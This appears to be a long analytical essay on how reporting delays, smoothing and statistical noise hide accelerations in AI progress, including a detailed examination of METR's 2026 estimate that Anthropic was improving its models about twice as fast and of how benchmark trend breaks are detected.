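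| Months since the speed-up | Delay in months | Internal frontier | Public frontier | Public gain over eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 4 | 140 | 135 | |
| 0 | 4 | 150 | 145 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 170 | 150 | 5 |
| 16 | 12 | 190 | 160 | 10 |
| 24 | 16 | 210 | 170 | 10 |

For the first eight months, the public still sees only models from the slower period, released at half the pace at which they were developed. The public frontier rises at only 7.5 points a year, which looks like a slowdown. When models from the faster period start to reach the public, the public frontier returns to its old rate of 15 points a year. Meanwhile, the gap between the two frontiers grows from 5 points to 40.

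A delay can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely without becoming obvious. In the example, it quadruples to 16 months in two years. If it then stays there, the public frontier starts rising at 30 points a year, two years after the internal frontier did. If the company instead releases its best model at that point, the public frontier jumps by 40 points in a day.

A shrinking delay causes the opposite error. If internal progress stays at 15 points a year but the delay falls from 12 months to 4 over a period of 16 months, the public frontier rises at 22.5 points a year. This false acceleration ends when the delay stops falling, and it cannot add more than the progress the company was holding back, which here was 15 points. The shorter delay releases 10 of them.

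The public frontier rises in steps, when new models are released. Between releases it stays flat and the delay grows by one day each day, so the formula describes an average over several releases. The average delay could lengthen if companies spent more time on safety testing or kept their best models for their own research, and competition could shorten it. Evaluation after release adds to the delay. If the time before release and the time needed for evaluation each grow by three months a year, together they are enough to hide a doubling of the pace.

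If companies published the date each model first reached its final performance, outsiders could plot models by that date and estimate the delay. Correcting the latest part of the chart would still be much harder than in an epidemic. Harris could estimate the usual delay from thousands of cases, but a leading AI company releases only a few major models a year. The data would also omit models the company never releases and any change in policy since the last release.

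### Smoothing is also a delay

Suppose there is no reporting delay at all, and we estimate the current pace by fitting a straight line to the past two years. If the pace doubled six months ago, three quarters of the data still come from the slower period. For many evenly spaced points, the slope of the fitted line relative to the old pace is

$$1 + (k-1)(3f^2 - 2f^3)$$

where k is the factor by which the pace increased and f is the share of the period that comes after the change. With k = 2 and f = 0.25, the result is about 1.16, so the fitted line is only 16% steeper although the pace has doubled.

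| Months since the pace doubled | Increase in the slope of a two-year line |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 18 | 84% |
| 24 | 100% |

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, gives the data points near both ends of the period the most influence on the slope. A change of pace in the last few months can therefore have a large effect on the slope, but at first it barely moves the data points away from the old trend. In the example above, three months at the faster pace put the indicator only 3.75 points above the old trend.

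Reporting delays make the smoothing worse. If every result arrives four months late, then six months after the change the data cover only two months of faster progress, and the fitted line is only 2% steeper. A line fitted to one year of data would respond sooner, but chance differences between models would affect it more.

### From research inputs to productivity

We can roughly order the main indicators of AI progress from those likely to move first to those likely to move last, assuming that a speed-up starts in research and spreads outwards.

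| Indicator | Example | Source of delay | Other reasons it might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inputs | Computing power used for experiments | Almost none | Companies spend more for smaller gains |
| Internal use | Share of research code written by AI | Staff have to change how they work | AI takes over easy work that wasn't holding research back |
| Internal models | Scores of unreleased models | Training has to finish | The company chooses which results to publish |
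| Release | Launch of a new public model | Safety testing and commercial decisions | A competitor's launch |
| Independent evaluation | Epoch's index or METR's time horizon | Access to the model and time for testing | Saturated or faulty tests |
| Revenue | Sales of AI services | Customers' budgets and contracts | Prices and marketing |
| Adoption | Share of companies using AI | Awareness, training and surveys | Occasional use counts the same as heavy use |
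| Productivity | Output per hour worked | Reorganising work and revising statistics | Anything else that affects the economy |

Internal use comes before internal models because researchers use today's model to build the next one. The order can vary. For example, a company might sell a model before any independent organisation has tested it, and monthly revenue figures might arrive before the results of an evaluation that takes months.

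In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) describe a pattern that fits this order. During 2025, the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to about 25%, and those on FrontierMath from about 10% to about 25%. More than half of professional developers on the programming site Stack Overflow said they used AI tools regularly. Yet evidence on productivity was mixed, and effects on the overall labour market were limited. Bengio and his co-authors point out that it takes time for people to fit AI into their work and for researchers to collect and analyse data on the results.

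Delay could explain this pattern, but so could benchmarks that exaggerate what models can do. Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work, and report that models succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. A single year's figures fit both explanations. Over time, economic effects that are merely late should catch up with the earlier benchmark gains, but part of the gap will remain if the benchmarks exaggerate what models can do.

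The reports that collect this evidence add a further delay. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which has more than 100 contributing experts and the support of about 30 countries. The first edition came out in January 2025, when reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain. By October these models were in everyday use, and the team published a shorter Key Update because the field was "evolving too quickly for a single annual report", according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

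With one report a year, someone who reads it just before the next edition relies on evidence at least 12 months old. At the ECI's recent rate, the best models would have gained 14 points in those 12 months. Two evenly spaced updates between editions would cut the wait to four months and the gain to less than 5 points, though writing and review time would add to both.

### Why faster adoption can lower measured productivity

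Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity statistics can not only lag but initially move in the wrong direction. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, computing or AI, is useful in many industries but requires companies to invest in new processes, training and software. Official statistics record much of this investment poorly. Companies seem to be using more labour to produce less, because the new methods and skills they are building aren't counted as output, so productivity growth looks too low. When the investments later pay off, the statistics count the extra output as productivity growth, which then looks too high. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, like the letter J.

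To see how this could hide an acceleration, imagine 100 identical companies with a combined output of 100. In the year a company adopts AI, it moves a tenth of its staff to reorganising its work, so its output falls by 10%. From the next year on, its output is 5% above the original level. The number of workers never changes, so output also measures productivity.

| Year | Steady adoption: new adopters | Steady adoption: output | Faster adoption: new adopters | Faster adoption: output |
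|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.0 | 10 | 99.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 99.5 | 20 | 98.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 100.0 | 40 | 97.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 100.5 | 30 | 100.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 101.0 | 0 | 105.0 |

In year 3, output is lower in the economy that is adopting AI faster, because more of its companies are still adjusting to AI, which lowers their output at first. Measured productivity then surges in years 4 and 5, as adoption slows and then stops. Someone watching only this indicator would see productivity fall while adoption was accelerating, and speed up only after that acceleration had ended.

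Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that including the unrecorded investments related to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017. That gap built up over many years, so the error in any one year's growth would be much smaller. The estimate also depends on a model, because the national accounts measure these investments poorly. It makes the mechanism plausible for AI but doesn't show how large the effect will be.

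Economic measures can hide a slowdown in the same way. A reader commenting on the article by Bengio and colleagues argues that businesses could still make enormous gains with existing models if AI development stopped, because most people don't yet know what those models can do. Revenue, adoption and productivity could then keep accelerating for years after progress in AI stalled.

### The cost of an earlier signal

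Early indicators may reveal a change of pace that late ones miss, but they are less closely tied to the outcome because more can happen in between. Doubling the computing power for research may not double the pace of progress if the easiest improvements have already been made. AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

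Todd finds several early signs ambiguous. In his view, researchers at AI companies already get clearly more done with AI's help, though the gain is probably too small to speed up progress much. The price of computing power might be rising, as we would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, but a chip shortage or a rush of new customers would also raise the price. Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal, although it comes later than the other two.

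False alarms are a particular problem when real accelerations are rare. Suppose we check an early indicator every quarter, and an acceleration begins in one quarter out of 20. The indicator detects 80% of accelerations but gives a false alarm in 10% of ordinary quarters. In 200 quarters, it would detect 8 of the 10 accelerations and raise 19 false alarms, so only about 30% of its signals would be right.

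If we waited for a second, independent indicator with the same error rates to confirm the first, about 77% of the confirmed signals would be correct. But we would lose time and miss more than a third of the real accelerations. Indicators of AI progress are also rarely independent. For instance, an investment boom could raise research spending, chip prices and the number of new models at once, even if each dollar bought less progress than before.

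If AI tools are speeding up a company's research, its internal models should start improving faster before its released models do, and its scores on independent tests should start rising faster last. If the later indicators don't accelerate within the usual delay, either the early signal was false or the delay has grown. Knowing when the company's models first existed would help us tell which.

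## Did public charts miss a speed-up at Anthropic in 2026?

Public charts probably did miss a speed-up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Over most of that period, Epoch's public chart kept rising at 14 to 16 points a year, depending on where the measurement starts and ends. Unreleased models explain only part of the difference, because Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times before METR added the newest ones. A larger part probably arises because the public chart follows the best released model from any company, and Anthropic seems to have spent the first months of its speed-up catching up to that level.

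### What METR could see and publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (in effect, credit for using its models), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

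*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount. METR also saw staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR therefore worked largely with numbers that Anthropic had produced.

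In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can examine the argument from benchmark scores but must take much of the rest on trust.

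### The estimate on Anthropic's index

The benchmark argument uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's slope ratio of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's earlier pace was about 15.5 points a year, according to figures it published in April 2026. At 1.9 times that pace, its index would rise 29 points a year, and the interval around 1.9 corresponds to 23 to 43 points a year. Even the low end is well above the 14 to 16 points a year on Epoch's public chart. These conversions are approximate because Anthropic may have revised its index since April.

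The confidence interval also leaves out part of the uncertainty. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks. A ratio of 1.1 would be almost no speed-up, so the result depends partly on METR's choices. We can't tell from the published range how many of the alternatives came out near 1.1, or how plausible they were.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, based partly on the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

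thezvi thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR's overall range is slightly wider than the interval from the index alone. The additional evidence evidently did not pin down the number, although it may have made METR more confident that the benchmark scores reflect real progress.

METR's earlier period starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it comes after the industry's upturn of April 2024. The new estimate therefore describes a speed-up on top of an already faster trend.

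According to NDTV, METR also makes a simpler comparison, finding that Anthropic appears to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025. This two-year period includes about six months from before the 2024 upturn, so its gains are slightly easier to match. Some retellings use a different baseline. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, for example, Cotra (2026) compares the past year with the twelve months before it.

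### A single jump or a lasting change?

Anthropic had published slope ratios for months before METR's report. The table lists them in order.

| Published | Source | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview system card, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
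| Before METR's report | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| November 2026 | METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |

The two April estimates differ mainly because they place the breakpoint at different models. The line after the breakpoint rises 28.8 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came out about four and a half months after Opus 4.5 but only two months after Opus 4.6, and each line gains about 11 points by then. One very strong model at the end of the data makes the line much steeper when the line covers only two months.

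We can't tell from so few models whether Anthropic's pace had changed or Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. Judging by the chart in the April card, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the old pace, Anthropic would have gained two to three points in the two months between them, so Mythos Preview was five or six points above the trend. The steeper fitted line would put it about nine points above.

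The two explanations predict different results later. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, the extra points stay the same as time passes, so the average pace since the breakpoint should drift back towards the old pace. The table shows how quickly this would happen if the old pace was 15 points a year and the jump came six months after October 2025.

| Months since October 2025 | Ratio after one 5-point jump | Ratio after one 9-point jump | Ratio if the pace stays at 1.9 times |
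|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.67 | 2.20 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.9 |
| 18 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 1.9 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 after a year fits a lasting change better than either jump. But its confidence interval includes 1.60, so the ratio alone doesn't rule out one large jump. The published estimates also don't form a consistent series, because Anthropic gave only a lower limit for Opus 5.5 and may have changed its breakpoint or its benchmarks between cards.

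The individual scores of the newer models are more informative than the ratio. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. He thinks the unreleased models' scores rule this out because they continue the steeper rise. Including these models raises the ratio only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but their scores make a lasting change of pace much more likely.

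### The gap between internal and public models

METR identified three recent unreleased Anthropic models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 had therefore existed for more than three months when METR's report appeared. If Anthropic was improving at 29 points a year, three months would add about seven points, which would take half a year at the public rate.

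A gap of this size shows that Anthropic's best internal model can be well ahead of its best public one. But by the delay formula, the delay before release would have to lengthen by almost six months in a year to hide a 1.9-fold speed-up completely. We can't tell from the dates for Models 2 to 4 whether Anthropic was holding its models back longer than it used to.

The ratio of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card is further evidence that secrecy wasn't the main reason. According to Infobae, METR says its own estimate is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. If the two estimates are otherwise comparable, the card's estimate includes more than three quarters of METR's increase over the old pace. The card may also have included some unreleased models, so 1.7 may not be the ratio for public models alone.

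Other companies also have models that outsiders can't test. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration is visible only when we count these internal models. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose published estimates had indicated a speed-up since April. Nobody has published a comparable study of the rest of the industry. If every leading company began holding models back for longer, Epoch's chart would understate the pace of all of them, and METR's data from one company couldn't show this. METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, doesn't fill this gap either, because it covers public models.

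### One company and the industry's frontier

Epoch's straight line is consistent with a speed-up at one company, because a company that starts behind can improve faster for a while without changing the industry's best score.

Suppose the leading company has a score of 150 and gains 15 points a year. A rival at 143 speeds up from 15 to 28.5 points a year. The rival catches up after about six months, and until then a chart of the best model's score keeps rising at 15 points a year. By the end of the year, the rival is at 171.5, so the best score has risen by 21.5 points. The rival's slope ratio is 1.9, but the chart's ratio over the whole year is only 1.4. If the rival had started 14 points behind, its speed-up would not have appeared on the chart for more than a year.

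Anthropic's scores suggest that much of its extra progress in early 2026 brought it up to the industry's trend. A line drawn from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year reaches 157 in early February 2026, 159 in early April and 162 in June. Opus 4.6 was about four points below the line in February, and Mythos Preview was about two points above it in April. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 on the public ECI, which matches the line in June. The scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are rough readings from Anthropic's chart, and its scale may not match Epoch's exactly.

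This explanation can't work for long. If Anthropic's public models lead the industry and improve by 29 points a year, Epoch's chart should be about seven points above its old trend line after six months. If it isn't, either Anthropic is holding back more of its progress or its own index exaggerates the speed-up.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Other companies may not have sped up as much as Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its own ratio too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If competitors' older models had inflated scores, including them would make earlier progress look too fast and the ratio too low.

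Even a ratio of 1.4 would raise a pace of 14 points a year to almost 20, which is more than Epoch's chart shows. The remaining difference of four to six points a year could come from unreleased models, benchmarks that only Anthropic has, or chance. Over a single year, that difference is smaller than the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### Was Anthropic's earlier progress unusually slow?

A ratio of two slopes can be large just because the earlier slope was low. METR says it could be overestimating the acceleration, in part because there are reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

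For this error to reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4, the earlier pace would have to be about 21 points a year instead of 15.5. To remove the speed-up entirely, it would have to be 29. The two models that anchor the public ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points and just under 14 months apart, which is a pace of 17 or 18 points a year. A pace of 29 points a year is still about 1.7 times that. A slow start could therefore explain part of the ratio, but it could explain all of it only if Anthropic had been improving much faster than the public frontier before October 2025.

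If Anthropic's baseline is low because the company improved slowly at first, its speed-up is real but partly a recovery to the normal pace. If the baseline is low because Anthropic's index gave the older models wrong scores, part of the speed-up never happened. Such scoring errors are more likely if few old models have results on the newer benchmarks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Using the fastest sustained rate avoids the problem of an unusually slow baseline and makes the threshold harder to meet than if the baseline were an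 average that included slow periods.

Cotra, who took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's estimates don't settle the matter, because the central value of 1.9 is just below two, the interval extends well to either side, and the fastest sustained rate may have been higher than METR's baseline. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so if Anthropic foresaw further acceleration, it could meet the condition before its measured pace had doubled.

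### Tasks with checkable answers

METR claims a doubling only for "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. If half of the work we care about is easy to check, and only that half has sped up, to 1.9 times its earlier pace, overall progress is about 1.45 times as fast as before.

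This would be a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's models are becoming useful twice as quickly. It explains the difference between the two charts less well, because the public ECI also consists largely of tasks with clear answers. It could account for the difference only if Anthropic's additional benchmarks contained an even larger share of such tasks, or if Anthropic had concentrated on them more than other companies did. Outsiders can't check the first possibility without seeing the internal benchmarks.

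The error could also be an underestimate. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's list of limitations in an unofficial German translation. The list includes evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. If so, a single slope for the whole year would understate the latest pace.

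### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR, which had data on training compute, is confident that faster scaling of that compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may still have grown. An index like the ECI behaves roughly like a logarithm, so compute that grows by the same percentage each year adds about the same number of points each year. Compute could raise the slope only if its percentage growth increased.

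METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI adds about 0.8 times the old pace and everything else adds 0.2, so without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

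Such a doubling would require a larger change in the research itself. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms and architecture that get more out of the same compute. If compute provided a share c of the earlier progress and keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{R - c}{1 - c}$$

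to raise the overall pace by a factor of R. With R = 2, this factor is 2.5 if compute provided a third of the earlier progress and 3 if it provided half. Cotra's own estimate of about 2.5 to 3 matches these two cases.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Using a simple model where labour and experimental compute are equally important, Cotra calculates that research labour must speed up by the square of the factor for the multipliers. She allows a range of 2 to 3 for that factor, so labour must speed up 4 to 9 times. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so she raises the estimate to around 10 times, close to the speed-up Anthropic's staff report for themselves.

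The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on how the model weights labour and experimental compute. If labour has twice the weight of compute, a 2.5-fold speed-up in multipliers needs about four times the labour instead of more than six. METR also treats the staff's answers as very weak evidence. Cotra's calculation is useful mainly for showing that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive to double the company's overall pace.

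Outsiders can assess Anthropic's faster pace of improvement more easily than its causes. METR could publish the AECI result, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI.

### Anthropic's reports and its response

METR had already criticised how Anthropic assessed its own acceleration. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not show this. The staff survey had too few participants and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and recommended more early-warning indicators.

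Anthropic published another risk report in August. METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This matters because outsiders had few other sources on Anthropic's unreleased models.

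METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks these models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the warning should have come almost four months before METR's assessment appeared.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, responded the day METR's report came out. He wrote in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not dispute the estimate of a doubling or give his own estimate.

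McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods. It applies less clearly to evidence about pace alone, though some measurements of pace may reveal which methods worked.

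Anthropic also has conflicting interests. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors might welcome rapid progress, but regulators might see it as a reason to intervene. McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and its position relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

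## How soon can statistics tell a faster trend from noise?

If releases scatter around the trend of an index like the ECI by about two points, it takes roughly six months to reliably detect a doubling of the pace and most of a year to detect a 50% speed-up. Until then, a straight line on the chart is only weak evidence that the pace hasn't changed. The answer also depends on where the comparison starts, which curve we fit and which models we include.

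### Fitting a line with one bend

A breakpoint fit looks for the date at which a trend changes slope. It describes the score y at time t by two straight lines that meet at a date τ:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

The last term is zero until τ, so the score rises at rate b before τ and b + c after it. The slope ratio is (b + c)/b. A computer fits the lines for many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error.

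This search makes false alarms more likely. Even a steady trend has random wiggles, and the search picks out the one that looks most like a bend. If we ran independent tests at ten dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, we would get at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about research experiments with that of human experts, shows how to correct for this. The researchers fitted a single line to a measure called the compute multiplier, for models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. Models in the middle of the period fell below the line and those at both ends lay above it, as we would expect if growth had sped up. They then created 3,000 artificial series without a break by resampling the line's errors, and ran the whole search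 on each. The real series had a clear break by this standard. The researchers also found a change in trend when they plotted the multiplier against the ECI instead of the release date, so a change in the pace of the ECI can't fully explain the break.

### Three months of releases or six

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and its pace doubles to 30. Each release lands above or below the trend by a random amount, with a standard deviation σ of 2 points. If n releases are evenly spaced over T years, the standard error of the fitted slope is

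$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12(n-1)}{n(n+1)}}$$

The table shows the error, in points a year, and the chance that an ordinary 5% significance test detects the change. It assumes that we know when the pace changed and have already learned the old pace and the amount of noise from earlier releases.

| Releases | Months covered | Error of the slope | Chance of detecting a doubling | Chance of detecting a 50% speed-up |
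|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 11.3 | 26% | 10% |
| 6 | 3 | 9.6 | 35% | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 5.7 | 75% | 26% |
| 6 | 6 | 4.8 | 88% | 35% |
| 6 | 12 | 2.4 | over 99% | 88% |

Waiting longer helps more than having more releases. Three releases over six months give a better estimate than six releases over three months, because at the faster pace the scores move further from the old trend in six months than in three.

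Suppose the measured slope equals the true value, 30 points a year. With three releases over three months, its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 52. This includes the old pace of 15, so an analyst would report "no significant acceleration". But the interval also includes 45, three times the old pace, so the data are too noisy to show whether the pace changed. With six releases over six months, the interval is 21 to 39, which excludes the old pace.

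Early estimates that reach significance are likely to be too high. In the three-month case, the estimated slope must exceed 37 points a year to be significant, so any significant estimate would imply a speed-up of at least 2.5 times, when the true speed-up is 2 times.

If a public index gained 14 points in a year with six record-setting releases, the same formula would give an interval of about 9 to 19 points. A straight chart would then be good evidence that the public frontier's pace had not doubled, but the pace could still have risen by a third. By contrast, the interval that Infobae reports for Anthropic's slope ratio excludes a steady pace.

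Real errors cancel out less than the formula assumes, because several releases may build on the same base model and all score too high or too low together. METR's chart is also noisier than this example. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart. Overlap is a crude test, because both models attempted many of the same tasks. Still, the post seems right that the chart shows the trend over several years but is unreliable over shorter periods.

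### A simulated speed-up

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how quickly their index could reveal a sudden acceleration. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years and improve steadily until 2027, when the pace rises by a chosen factor. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Each model is scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and its ability includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. They estimated abilities from the scores and fitted two lines with one breakpoint to the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

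They tested speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8 times, several levels of noise, and cases where all models or only a quarter of them sped up. With baseline noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference.

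Detection within two to three months is much faster than our table suggests, mainly because the artificial data are plentiful. Noise of 0.05 units is about 1.2 points on today's ECI, and 600 models in ten years is 15 every three months. If all of them counted, the slope error after three months would be about 4 points a year, small enough for a doubling to stand out. The real frontier has far fewer releases, and their scores arrive late. The published formula also adds noise only to models released before the break. This may be a misprint, but if the program does the same, detection was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice.

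The method also raised many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if it detected every real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. In that case, an alarm should raise a 20% estimate of the chance of a doubling to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

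The fit assumes exactly one break, with a straight line on either side. The researchers built the artificial data that way. If the real pace rose in 2024 and again in late 2025, a fit with one break would have to place it at one of these dates or somewhere between them, and the slope ratio might describe neither change.

On real data, the slope ratio of 1.95 at the April 2024 break fell just short of the threshold of 2, so the rule failed to detect the best-documented acceleration in the field. If the true ratio is exactly 2, an unbiased estimate will fall below this threshold about half the time, however much data we collect. It would be better to check whether the ratio is above 1 by more than noise can explain, though this could not show whether the bend came from faster progress or, as Lewis suspects, from a change in the tests.

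### Eight curves, four indicators

Epoch AI avoided relying on a single kind of bend. Its April 2026 study fitted eight curves to each of its four indicators.

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|
| Global linear | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning and non-reasoning models each have their own constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | It changes once or not at all, whichever the data favour after a penalty for complexity |
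| Log-augmented linear | It rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well by following the noise. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. Epoch fitted the curve to the early models, measured its error on later ones, added one more observation to the early group, and repeated. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. For the ECI, the first predictions used data up to June 2024.

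The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the log time horizon and the mathematics index. On these indicators, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

Epoch AI can't determine a precise growth rate because several other steepening curves did about as well on individual indicators. To see which curves were close to the best, it removed single observations or blocks of days and checked whether the ranking changed. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

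"Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes that happened within a few months. Developers began using more computing power to generate answers, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and released models that write out their reasoning. The study can't separate the effects of these changes. Epoch AI also chose the split in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had little reason to include that split among the candidates.

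The comparison doesn't show whether the pace was still rising in spring 2026. Suppose one curve has a constant pace and another's pace grows by 5 points a year every year. After six months, their predictions differ by only about 0.6 points, far less than the noise of a single release in our example. A six-month prediction test is good at rejecting a curve that is already wrong, but it can't reliably distinguish curves that are only starting to diverge.

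### Where the METR trend starts

The three doubling times in METR's January 2026 release differ by more than a factor of two, depending on the first year of data included. METR also published the results for its older, smaller task suite.

| Models included since | Doubling time in days, old suite | Doubling time in days, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
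| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The new suite's longest trend reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023. All three periods end with the latest models, so the 196-day figure already includes the fast growth since 2024. Comparing 2024 onwards with only the years before it would show a larger change.

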